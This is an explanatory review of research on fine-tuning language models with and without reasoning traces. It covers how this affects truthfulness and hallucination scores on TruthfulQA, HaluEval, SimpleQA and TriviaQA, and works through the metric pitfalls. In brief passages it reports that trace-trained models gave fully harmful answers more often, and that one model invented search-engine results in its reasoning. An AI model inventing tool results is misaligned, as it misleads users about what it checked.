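# Fine-tuning with and without reasoning traces: effects on truthfulness and hallucination

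## The two kinds of fine-tuning and how factual reliability is measured

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by computing a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. General training on web pages and books gives the model fluency and a store of facts. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant or makes it better at certain tasks, such as mathematics.

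Since late 2024, many developers have fine-tuned models to write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. This training has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, but whether it makes a model more or less reliable about plain facts depends on details of the training data and the test that are easy to confuse.

### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer supplies prompts and the responses the model should give, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those responses. People can write the responses, but often another model, usually a stronger one, writes them. This is called distillation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solve mathematics problems. They kept the responses that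 ended in the correct result and used them as training targets for a 14-billion-parameter model. A finer-grained form of distillation trains the student model to match the teacher model's probabilities over the vocabulary at each position, not just the token the teacher wrote. Ghita and Desai (2026) study this form in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of training on target text. A reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Huan and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get that response's advantage. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one response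 in four is right, the right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When the reward depends only on the final answer, as it did in their experiment, the reasoning can take any form that raises the success rate, even if it contains false statements.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They point out that data, rewards, optimisation and the treatment of reasoning steps often change together, so a label such as "RL-only" or "SFT+RL" usually describes a whole training recipe rather than a single cause.

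A reasoning trace is a chain of thought recorded as training data. It usually sits between special opening and closing tags so that software can separate it from the answer. Some models, such as Qwen3, let the user switch the trace on or off, and the "on" setting is called thinking mode. A model without this setting will often reason in writing if prompted to. In either case, the trace is generated text like any other, and Yu and colleagues caution that it is not necessarily a record of the computation that produced the answer.

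### One question, two targets

The difference between the two kinds of SFT is easiest to see on a single question. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a collection of trivia questions, includes one that asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The trace below is invented and based on the evidence passage that accompanies the question.

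| Kind of fine-tuning | Reasoning trace in the target | Answer in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer | None | *The Guns of Navarone* |
| Trace | The campaign was fought in 1943 over islands that Italy had held. The battle for Leros inspired a 1957 novel, *The Guns of Navarone*. A film with the same title came out in 1961, and it is about a commando raid, so it fits. | *The Guns of Navarone* |

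An answer counts as direct if no separate reasoning trace comes before it, even if the answer itself shows a few lines of working, as an answer to a mathematics problem might.

The trace target contains several factual claims that the direct target lacks, and the model learns to reproduce all of them, right or wrong. Developers commonly filter traces by the final answer alone. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) collected 3,434 traces with correct final answers from two reasoning models, but acknowledged that the intermediate reasoning was not guaranteed to be accurate. They therefore also built a second set, for which they gave the models relevant facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) before the models wrote their traces.

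### What the loss counts

SFT adjusts the model so as to reduce a number called the loss. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target. The standard loss, as Zhang and colleagues give it, is the mean negative log-probability of the target tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A token the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

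Every token counts equally in this average, so length matters. Take a target with a 1,000-token trace and a 50-token answer. The answer supplies 50 of the 1,050 terms, or about 5%:

$$L \approx 0.95\,L_{\text{trace}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

where each $L$ on the right is the mean over that part. In direct-answer fine-tuning on the same 50 tokens, the answer supplies 100% of the terms. These lengths are realistic. The ordinary traces that Zhang and colleagues collected average 990 tokens and the answers 52, which puts the answer's share at 5.0%.

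The 5% counts terms in the loss, which can contribute unequally to learning. Trace tokens add little if the model already predicts them easily, as can happen when it wrote the traces itself. Direct-answer fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer given the question alone. Trace fine-tuning raises its probability given the question and the trace, which has often already named the answer, as in the example above. Much of the recall then happens inside the trace, and the answer tokens that follow are close to copying. The 5% therefore understates how much trace fine-tuning trains the fact itself.

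Several groups nevertheless regard the imbalance as a defect. Ghita and Desai average the loss over the trace and over the answer separately and then combine the two averages:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{trace}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5. With the lengths in the example, each answer token then weighs 20 times as much as a trace token. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, also weights the trace and the answer separately. It counts the closing tag as part of the answer, to encourage the model to stop reasoning and commit to an answer. The problem is most severe when the answer is a single word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) deals with models that reason at length before labelling a text safe or unsafe, so the label is a tiny part of the target. Two studies that both report fine-tuning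 on traces may therefore have weighted the answer very differently.

### Training format and answering format

How a model was trained and how it answers are separate choices. A model fine-tuned on direct answers can still be told to reason first, and a developer can suppress the trace in a model fine-tuned on traces, so there are four combinations of training and answering. The accuracies in this table are invented to show what can go wrong.

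| | Answers directly | Writes a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct-answer fine-tuning** | 40% correct | 44% correct |
| **Trace fine-tuning** | 36% correct | 46% correct |

Testing each model in the format it was trained for mixes the effect of training on traces with the effect of reasoning before answering. In that comparison, the trace-trained model scores 46% and the model trained without traces scores 40%. When both answer directly, the trace-trained model scores 36%, four points below the other. Reasoning before answering raises its score by ten points, which produces the six-point lead in the first comparison.

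To isolate the effect of training format, a study has to compare the two fine-tuned models under the same answering format (down a column of the table). The effect of thinking at the time of the answer has to be measured within one model, by changing only whether it thinks (along a row). The effect of training may differ between the columns (−4 and +2 in the table), and only a study with all four cells can detect that. A study also needs to test the starting model in the same two ways to show that fine-tuning damaged anything. Without those results, a gap between the two fine-tuned models could equally mean that one improved more than the other.

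Yu and colleagues also require training experiments to start from the same model and to control every training choice except the one under study. An experiment on answering has to hold the trained model fixed, and both kinds of experiment need the same test items and graders. Published designs often miss one of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues compare a starting model that answers directly, the same model prompted to reason, and versions fine-tuned on two kinds of trace. They don't fine-tune a version on direct answers, so their design cannot isolate the effect of including a trace. Ghita and Desai have an answer-only dataset made by deleting the reasoning, but it covers chat, code, mathematics and science, while their reasoning dataset covers only chat. For that reason, they don't treat the pair as a test of removing traces. Huan and colleagues come closer to meeting the conditions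 because they produced both formats by running the same teacher in thinking and non-thinking modes.

### Accuracy, hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is generated content that lacks support. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, distinguish two forms. A factuality hallucination is false about the world, such as the claim that Charles Lindbergh was the first person to walk on the moon. A faithfulness hallucination departs from a text the model was given, such as a document to summarise. A model can produce either without the other. For example, a summary may include a true statement that has no basis in the document.

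On a test of short questions, a response can be correct, wrong or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is usually the share answered wrongly, though some authors divide the wrong responses by attempted questions only, which gives a higher figure whenever the model abstains. Some tests add another grade. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) marks an answer "partially correct" if it is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

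For long responses, the hallucination rate also depends on whether the denominator is statements or responses. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, that reports both the proportion of false statements within responses and the proportion of responses with at least one false statement. If every response makes 20 statements and one of them is false, the first rate is 5% and the second is 100%.

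Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together. Suppose that a model answers the same 100 questions before and after some fine-tuning that discourages abstention:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong (hallucination rate) | 30 | 55 |
| Abstained | 40 | 5 |
| Correct as a share of attempts | 50% | 42% |
| Responses that assert nothing false | 70 | 45 |
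| Correct minus wrong | 0 | −15 |

The model now attempts 35 questions that it previously left unanswered. If its other answers stay the same, it gets 10 of the 35 right and 25 wrong. Accuracy rises by a third, and the hallucination rate nearly doubles. More guessing alone can produce both changes, even if the model has not learned or forgotten any facts.

"Truthfulness" has two meanings in this literature. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a response truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. Abstentions therefore count as truthful, and truthfulness in the example falls from 70 to 45. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthfulness score, shown in the last row of the table, as a weighted sum of accuracy, abstention and hallucination, with default weights of 1, 0 and −1. A model that abstained on every question would score 100 on the first definition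 and 0 on the second.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, offer another summary, the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. In the example, it rises from 37.5 to 41.0 even though the model makes 25 more false statements. They recognise that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a penalty instead: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds $p/(1+p)$, which is one half for $p=1$ and 90% for $p=9$. The choice of $p$ is a judgement about how much harm a false answer does, which no test can settle.

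Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, 75% of them are correct. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model to state it as a percentage, or by asking the same question 100 times and taking the frequency of the most common answer. A model can be well calibrated but inaccurate, for example if it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence. A well-calibrated model may also answer when it should abstain, since it can report low confidence and still give an answer.

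### Four benchmarks

**TruthfulQA** has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out misconceptions that a model could pick up by imitating human text. For example, the tempting false answer to a question about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot is arthritis. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without that filter. Human graders score the model's written answers for truth and, separately, for informativeness, because "No comment" counts as true. In 2021, the best GPT-3 set-up gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% were both true and informative. A fine-tuned grading model, GPT-judge, can replace the human graders for truth, and it agreed with them on 90–96% of answers from models outside its training data.

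TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which Hong and colleagues include in their leaderboard as MC2. The scorer computes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer and reports the share of the total probability that goes to the true ones. In this standard form the model generates no text, so a reasoning model's MC2 score reflects how it performs without a reasoning trace.

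**HaluEval** instead tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in text it didn't write. To build it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write plausible false versions of 30,000 answers, dialogue replies and summaries, and added 5,000 human-checked ChatGPT responses to general queries. For the generated items, the tested model sees either the true or the false version, picked at random, and must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it contains a hallucination. The score is accuracy. A model could score well and still freely invent facts in its own answers.

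Random guessing scores about 50% on HaluEval's generated items, but Li and colleagues report that Alpaca, an early open model, scored 6.68% on the question-answering part. They attribute poor results to how closely the true and false versions resemble each other. That would explain a score near 50%, but hardly one near zero. A score that low suggests that the model consistently gave the opposite of the correct answer or, more probably, that the scorer could not parse its replies as a valid "Yes" or "No". Very low HaluEval scores are therefore weak evidence about factual knowledge, and fine-tuning that changes how a model formats its replies could produce them.

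**SimpleQA**, the benchmark of Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, comes closest to measuring recall and abstention together. Each of its 4,326 short questions has a single answer that should not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference is marked incorrect even if it also expresses uncertainty. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore far higher than users would see on ordinary questions, and are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misleads people. The benchmark's own error rate is about 3%.

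**TriviaQA** contains about 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites. Joshi and colleagues designed it as a reading test with evidence documents attached, but researchers now often run it closed-book, with the question alone, to measure recall. Its main score is exact match with the reference answer or, if the answer is a Wikipedia entry, with one of its listed alternative names. A second score, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Under exact match, "Napoleonic" fails if the reference is "Napoleonic Wars", and a model that has learned to answer in full sentences may lose points unless the scorer first extracts the name. TriviaQA also has no category for abstention, so "I don't know" is scored the same as a wrong name, whereas SimpleQA would record it as not attempted and TruthfulQA would count it as true. A fall in TriviaQA accuracy may therefore reflect lost knowledge,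 more caution or a change in answer format.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a response with a single number. Usually, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The model is then trained to score the preferred response higher, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people would choose. Developers use these scores as the reward in RL when there is no answer key, and some evaluations report the average score as a measure of quality.

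The reward model's score reflects truth only to the extent that the people comparing responses noticed errors and cared about them. The model does not look anything up. It can score a fluent answer with a wrong date above a plain "I don't know", and the people who made the training comparisons may not have penalised a false claim that would have taken ten minutes to check. The scale also has no natural zero. A rise in the average means that people would probably prefer the new responses, but it does not show whether they would prefer them for being more accurate, longer or better organised. GPT-judge is also a fine-tuned model that grades answers, but it was trained on labels of true and false, so its grades concern truth, though only for the questions in TruthfulQA.

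## Qwen3-14B trained on the same mathematics problems with and without reasoning traces

Few experiments fine-tune the same starting model on two sets of answers to the same problems, one with reasoning traces and one without. Huan and colleagues did this with mathematics problems and added a third version trained with RL. They then tested all three on tasks outside mathematics, including HaluEval. In HaluEval, a model must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text contains a hallucination. Both SFT models scored close to zero, while the RL model scored slightly above the starting model. Most of the SFT models' fall probably comes from the form of their replies rather than from a lost ability to recognise false statements.

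### Training and scores

Huan and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. They collected about 47,000 mathematics problems, the easier ones from one public dataset and the harder ones from another. Qwen3-32B generated the SFT targets, in thinking mode for one version and non-thinking mode for the other. The RL version was trained on the same problems.

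SFT ran for 1.5 passes through the data with 512 examples per update, or about 138 updates. RL ran for 140 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was 50 times higher in SFT than in RL.

| Accuracy, % | Starting model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
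| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Mean of the last four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage, MC-TACO tests common sense about time (such as how long an event usually lasts), and IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether a response follows instructions about its form. Huan and colleagues call these four tests "non-reasoning" tasks. They conclude that SFT often makes a model lose general abilities, while RL preserves them. They report a similar pattern among more than 20 released models.

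Including reasoning traces in the training data made little difference on three of the four tests. The two SFT models are one point apart on HaluEval and IFEval, and less than four apart on CoQA. On MC-TACO, however, the model trained on traces scored 38.2 and the model trained without them scored 66.1.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise these results in a single number, the Transferability Index, which gives the opposite ranking of the two SFT models. It starts from the relative change on each benchmark. If $R_b^{0}$ is the starting model's score on benchmark $b$ and $R_b$ the score after training, the mean relative change over a group of benchmarks $B_g$ is

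$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b - R_b^{0}}{R_b^{0}}$$

The index for non-reasoning tasks divides the mean change on those tasks by the mean change in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{non}}}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The mathematics group has four benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The model trained on traces improved by 300%, 298% and 41% on the first three and fell by 10% on the last, for a mean of +157%. Its relative losses on CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval were 83%, 44%, 39% and 94%, a mean of −65%. The same arithmetic for all three models gives:

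| | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative change, mathematics | +157% | +18% | +176% |
| Mean relative change, non-reasoning tasks | −65% | −45% | +52% |
| Transferability Index | −41 | −250 | +29 |

The index measures how much a model loses elsewhere for each unit it gains in mathematics. The model trained without traces lost less, but its index is six times worse because it gained so little in mathematics. The index might matter to a developer who wants a fixed improvement in mathematics, but it does not measure a model's total loss.

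When the gain in mathematics is small, the index is also unstable. Each AIME competition has 30 problems. If the model without traces had solved one more problem in each, its mean gain in mathematics would have been 33% instead of 18%, and its index −135 instead of −250, with no change in its other abilities. The same division can flatter a model. On a separate group of scientific, coding and planning tasks, the two SFT models have almost identical average scores, 45.3 with traces and 45.2 without. The published index for that group is +69 with traces and +742 without. (The benchmark scores give +86 for the first figure.)

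Relative changes also give a lot of weight to tests on which the starting model scored low. The CoQA score rose 182% under RL, from 10.0 to 28.2, and that one benchmark accounts for almost nine-tenths of the RL model's positive result on non-reasoning tasks.

### Why the HaluEval scores fell almost to zero

Huan and colleagues scored HaluEval with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a testing program. They gave the models no worked examples, took one response per item and averaged accuracy over the question-answering, dialogue and summary parts. They don't report how the program handled replies it could not parse as "Yes" or "No".

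Suppose that it counted such replies as wrong. Write $v$ for the share of replies that the program can read and $a$ for the accuracy of those replies. The score is then

$$S = v \times a$$

If the readable replies are at least as accurate as guessing, the share of replies that are readable, $v$, can be at most twice the score, $S$. On that assumption, at most 4.6% of replies from the model trained on traces were readable, and at most 6.6% from the model trained without them. As with Alpaca's very low score on the same benchmark, mostly unreadable replies are a more likely explanation than a model that consistently gives the opposite of the correct answer. The starting model's score of 35.7 is also below the guessing rate, which suggests that more than a quarter of its replies were unreadable.

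A comparison in the appendix supports this explanation. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B as Alibaba released it, after its full training as an assistant. It scored 70.7 on HaluEval in non-thinking mode and 5.5 in thinking mode. Its scores also fell from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA and from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval. Both modes use the same parameters, so the model cannot have lost its knowledge of the facts. Some models with no reasoning training also scored near zero on HaluEval, including the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B (2.9) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.1).

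Huan and colleagues give an example of how a reasoning trace can lower a model's score. The prompt asks for a resignation email but first requires the model to repeat the request word for word, with nothing before it. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model trained on traces broke the rule by beginning "Okay, so I need to write an email", then went over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens without producing the email. Removing the trace before scoring would have excused the opening, but the response would still have failed because it never produced the email. The low IFEval score may therefore reflect a real decline in instruction following as well as an artefact of scoring.

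The model trained without traces must have scored near zero for a slightly different reason, because it had not learned to write a separate trace. It had seen thousands of worked mathematical solutions and very likely answered HaluEval's questions in the same style, with paragraphs of working where the program expected one word. This is an inference, since Huan and colleagues don't publish the replies. Either way, a score of 2.3 or 3.3 is poor evidence that a model has acquired false beliefs. The RL model's rise from 35.7 to 40.7 also doesn't show that it became better at spotting falsehoods, because its score would rise in the same way if the program could read a few more of its replies.

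### MC-TACO and HeadQA

The MC-TACO result is harder to dismiss, because the scores are not near zero and the two SFT models differ by 28 points. Each MC-TACO item pairs a question with a candidate answer, and the model has to judge whether the answer is plausible. The model trained without traces and the released Qwen3-14B in thinking mode both scored 66.1, while two other released reasoning models both scored exactly 33.9. These two scores add up to 100, so some of the models may have given the same judgment on every item, whatever the question.

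We would expect this pattern if about a third of the candidate answers are plausible and some models give the same answer to every item. A model that always answered "no" would score 66.1, and one that always answered "yes" would score 33.9. The starting model scored 67.7, barely better than always answering "no". The model trained on traces scored 38.2, which may mean that its default answer switched from "no" to "yes". The model trained without traces may appear stable only because it kept answering "no". The item-level replies would show whether this happened, but they have not been published. Without them, the largest difference between the two formats in this experiment does not show that traces damaged the model's understanding of time.

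HeadQA, which Huan and colleagues group with the reasoning tasks, comes closer to testing factual knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions come from professional examinations in medicine, pharmacology, nursing and related fields. The starting model scored 37.6, the model trained on traces 34.8, the one trained without them 35.0 and the RL model 40.2. Both SFT models scored slightly lower than the starting model, by less than three points, and they differed from each other by only 0.2, so the traces had no visible effect on the loss.

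### Worked steps in the non-thinking targets

With thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-32B produces no separate trace but still normally explains its solution to a mathematics problem. Huan and colleagues describe their SFT targets in general as chains of thought. The released Qwen3-14B probably also explains its solutions in non-thinking mode, since it solved 82.2% of MATH500 that way, which would be very difficult if it wrote only the final number. The experiment therefore compares training on a long exploratory trace followed by a solution with training on an explained solution alone. It does not test training on bare answers.

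The two training sets may also differ in difficulty. Huan and colleagues discarded responses with wrong final answers, and a teacher solves more hard problems when it thinks first. The set without traces would therefore contain fewer of the hardest problems, unless they sampled until the teacher had solved the same problems in both modes. Each SFT model also answered the test questions in the style it had learned, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training format from that of answering format.

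### Drift inside the models and in their wording

To explain why SFT and RL gave such different results, Huan and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the starting model. Their first measure concerns hidden states, the long lists of numbers with which each layer of a model represents the text it is processing. They ran the same queries through the models before and after training and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They kept the first two directions, calculated the average position of the hidden states along them at each layer, and averaged over all the layers. This gives one point $\mathbf{z}$ for each model. The PCA shift is the distance between the points:

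$$d = \lVert \mathbf{z}^{\text{updated}} - \mathbf{z}^{\text{original}} \rVert$$

The RL model moved least on every group of tasks, which fits the idea that RL preserves what a model already has. The rest of the comparison fits badly:

| Model | PCA shift on non-reasoning tasks | Mean non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-14B, non-thinking | 129.8 | 70.1 |
| SFT without traces | 113.7 | 29.0 |
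| SFT with traces | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| RL | 36.9 | 53.2 |

The model trained without traces shifted three times as far as the one trained with them but had a higher average score. The RL model and the model trained with traces shifted almost equally far, but their scores differ by 32 points. The released model shifted furthest and scored best. A large shift can therefore accompany either damage or useful training, such as learning to follow instructions.

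A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If the models give token $t$ the probabilities $p(t)$ and $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree completely. A change from an even split between two tokens to a 90–10 split gives about 0.37. The model trained without traces diverged from the starting model by 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval. The RL model diverged by only 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, and the IFEval figure is roughly equivalent to a change from an even split to 60–40.

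Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the starting model ranked each token in the text that each trained model wrote. The average change in rank was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without traces. On one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's response, compared with 390 in the response from the model trained on traces. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Both models reached the correct answer, but the SFT response was much longer, which by itself raises the count. These measures show that SFT changed how the models wrote far more than RL did, but wording can change without affecting factual accuracy.

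### Longer training on the same responses

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that Huan and colleagues stopped training too early. They started from the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and used the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode. They built a set of 20,480 mathematics examples with traces from the teacher's correct responses, then made a second set by deleting the traces and keeping the step-by-step solutions that followed. The two sets contain the same problems and the same final text, so they match more closely than sets made by running the teacher twice. Training lasted eight epochs, or 640 updates of 256 examples each.

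On several tests, the model trained on traces first got worse and then recovered. After 20 updates, its score had fallen from 64.2 to 36.1 on IFEval and from 61.8 to 37.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Its average response on MMLU-Pro had grown from about 850 tokens to 27,200. By the end of training, it scored 68.9 on IFEval and 74.4 on MMLU-Pro, where its responses were about 4,100 tokens long. Ren and colleagues infer that a model first imitates the length and look of the traces and only later learns to use the methods in them. Someone who tests a model early in training can therefore mistake a temporary drop for permanent damage.

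Short training explains part of the earlier result, but not the collapse on HaluEval. When Ren and colleagues trained for one epoch, IFEval fell to 54.3, well below the starting score. In their one-epoch run with traces, however, HaluEval rose from 54.7 to 76.0. Even at its lowest in the longer run, HaluEval was 50.6, which is about the level of guessing and far above the 2.3 in the earlier result.

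Short training also does not explain why Huan and colleagues' model trained without traces lost 28 points on IFEval. Ren and colleagues' version had no comparable dip at the checkpoints they report, scoring 61.6 after 10 updates and 66.8 after 40, so some other difference in training or scoring must be responsible. The test set-up can also make a large difference. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 35.7 on HaluEval in Huan and colleagues' tests and 54.7 in Ren and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same testing program, but Ren and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, sampled 3,000 of the items and told the model that its answer had to be "Yes" or "No".

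Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models and also ran TruthfulQA with written answers and fine-tuned models as graders. The scores at the end of training were:

| Starting model | HaluEval: start | With traces | Without traces | TruthfulQA, true: start | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 71.3 | 56.2 | 84.7 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
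| Qwen3-4B | 50.8 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8 | 59.4 | 49.1 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

Neither format made any of these models worse than its starting point on either measure. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the two formats differed by about two points on both tests. The smaller models scored 10 to 15 points higher on HaluEval after training with traces than without them, but slightly lower on truth in TruthfulQA.

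The TruthfulQA scores of the small models overstate the benefit of training on traces, because an uninformative answer counts as true. Only 62.5% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were informative after training on traces, compared with 99.8% after training without them. Its answers averaged 22,100 tokens after training on traces and about 740 after training without them. At one earlier checkpoint in the training on traces, 98.0% of its answers counted as true but only 42.4% as informative, so much of its measured truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

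The gains on HaluEval probably have little to do with new knowledge either. In another run, Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The traces contained arithmetic and trial and error but no facts about the world, and the model's HaluEval score still rose from 54.7 to 72.3. HaluEval supplies background text with many of its items, so a model can raise its score by checking that text more carefully or by ending with a clear "Yes" or "No".

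Data quality mattered even without traces. Ren and colleagues also trained on short, human-written solutions to the same mathematics problems, and many of these solutions had missing steps. This training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 84.7% to 72.5%, while training on the teacher's solutions without traces raised it to 95.3%. The 23-point gap between these two results is far larger than any gap in the table between the versions with and without traces.

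Each model again answered in the style it had learned, but the design can still detect a large effect of format. On a set of harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter starting model gave a fully harmful answer 20.0% of the time. Training without traces raised this to 23.3%, and training with them raised it to 53.7%. The same model's HaluEval and TruthfulQA results show no difference that large.

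Ren and colleagues also ran RL with the same problems, batch size and number of updates as SFT. The RL model scored 67.5 or 70.9 on HaluEval, depending on how they rewarded the required response format, against 72.8 for SFT with traces. RL therefore did not show the large advantage that Huan and colleagues found. However, this is not a fair test of RL at its best, because the model reached at most 19.7 on AIME 2024, where Huan and colleagues' RL model reached 55.7. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that RL is sensitive to reward design and that they did not match total computation.

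### Paired data at five model sizes

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with far more data in *Scale or Reason?* (first titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*). They used two datasets, one of 1.3 million general prompts and one of 300,000 mathematics prompts. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on the answers.

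The scoring avoids the main weakness of the HaluEval results, because a long trace could not obscure a correct answer. Three judge models each extracted the final answer from a response, ignored the reasoning before it and compared the answer with the reference, and the majority verdict was used. The table gives the average score on three general tests with open-ended answers: CoQA, IFEval and SQuAD, which consists of questions about a passage.

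| Parameters | General data: without traces | With traces | Mathematics data: without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.9 | 41.3 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 37.0 | 60.5 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 52.2 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 56.4 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 66.1 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

After training on general data, the models with traces did better than those without at every size. After training on mathematics alone, they did worse, but the gap shrank from 23.6 points in the smallest model to 1.6 in the largest. Boizard and colleagues attribute the loss to the reasoning format, since the models trained on mathematics without traces did not show it. But the same format helped when the data were general, which complicates that conclusion. Traces seem to do harm when the model is small and the traces come only from a narrow subject.

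The 14-billion-parameter result is most relevant to Huan and colleagues' experiment. They also trained a model of that size on mathematics alone and tested it on CoQA and IFEval, and their CoQA scores were 1.7 with traces and 5.3 without. When graded by judges that look for the final answer, a model of the same size averages about 70 on a group of tests that includes CoQA, whether or not it was trained on traces. The starting models and datasets differ, but the contrast strengthens the case that Huan and colleagues' lowest scores reflect how they extracted answers.

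The same teacher wrote the answers in both formats, but it is more accurate when it reasons, especially in mathematics, so the data with traces may also contain more correct answers. Boizard and colleagues also did not measure hallucination. CoQA and SQuAD supply the passage that contains the answer, and the study's multiple-choice tests of general knowledge record only whether the model picked the right option. None of the 18 benchmarks counts invented claims or gives the model credit for saying it does not know.

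### An early test of factual recall

Short factual questions asked without supporting text test something closer to what most people mean by hallucination. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *O1 Replication Journey*, soon after OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. They were trying to reproduce o1's abilities by distillation and wanted to know whether long reasoning learned from mathematics would help on other tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 10,750 mathematics examples in Chinese and English, chosen for responses in which the model reflects on its own work.

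Accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, from 10.58% to 10.41%, a difference of about seven questions. It fell from 47.08% to 45.76% on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, and from 69.08% to 62.65% on the general questions of another Chinese test, ChineseFactEval. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores largely to the longer reasoning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote as though it were using a search engine, which it did not have, and invented the results.

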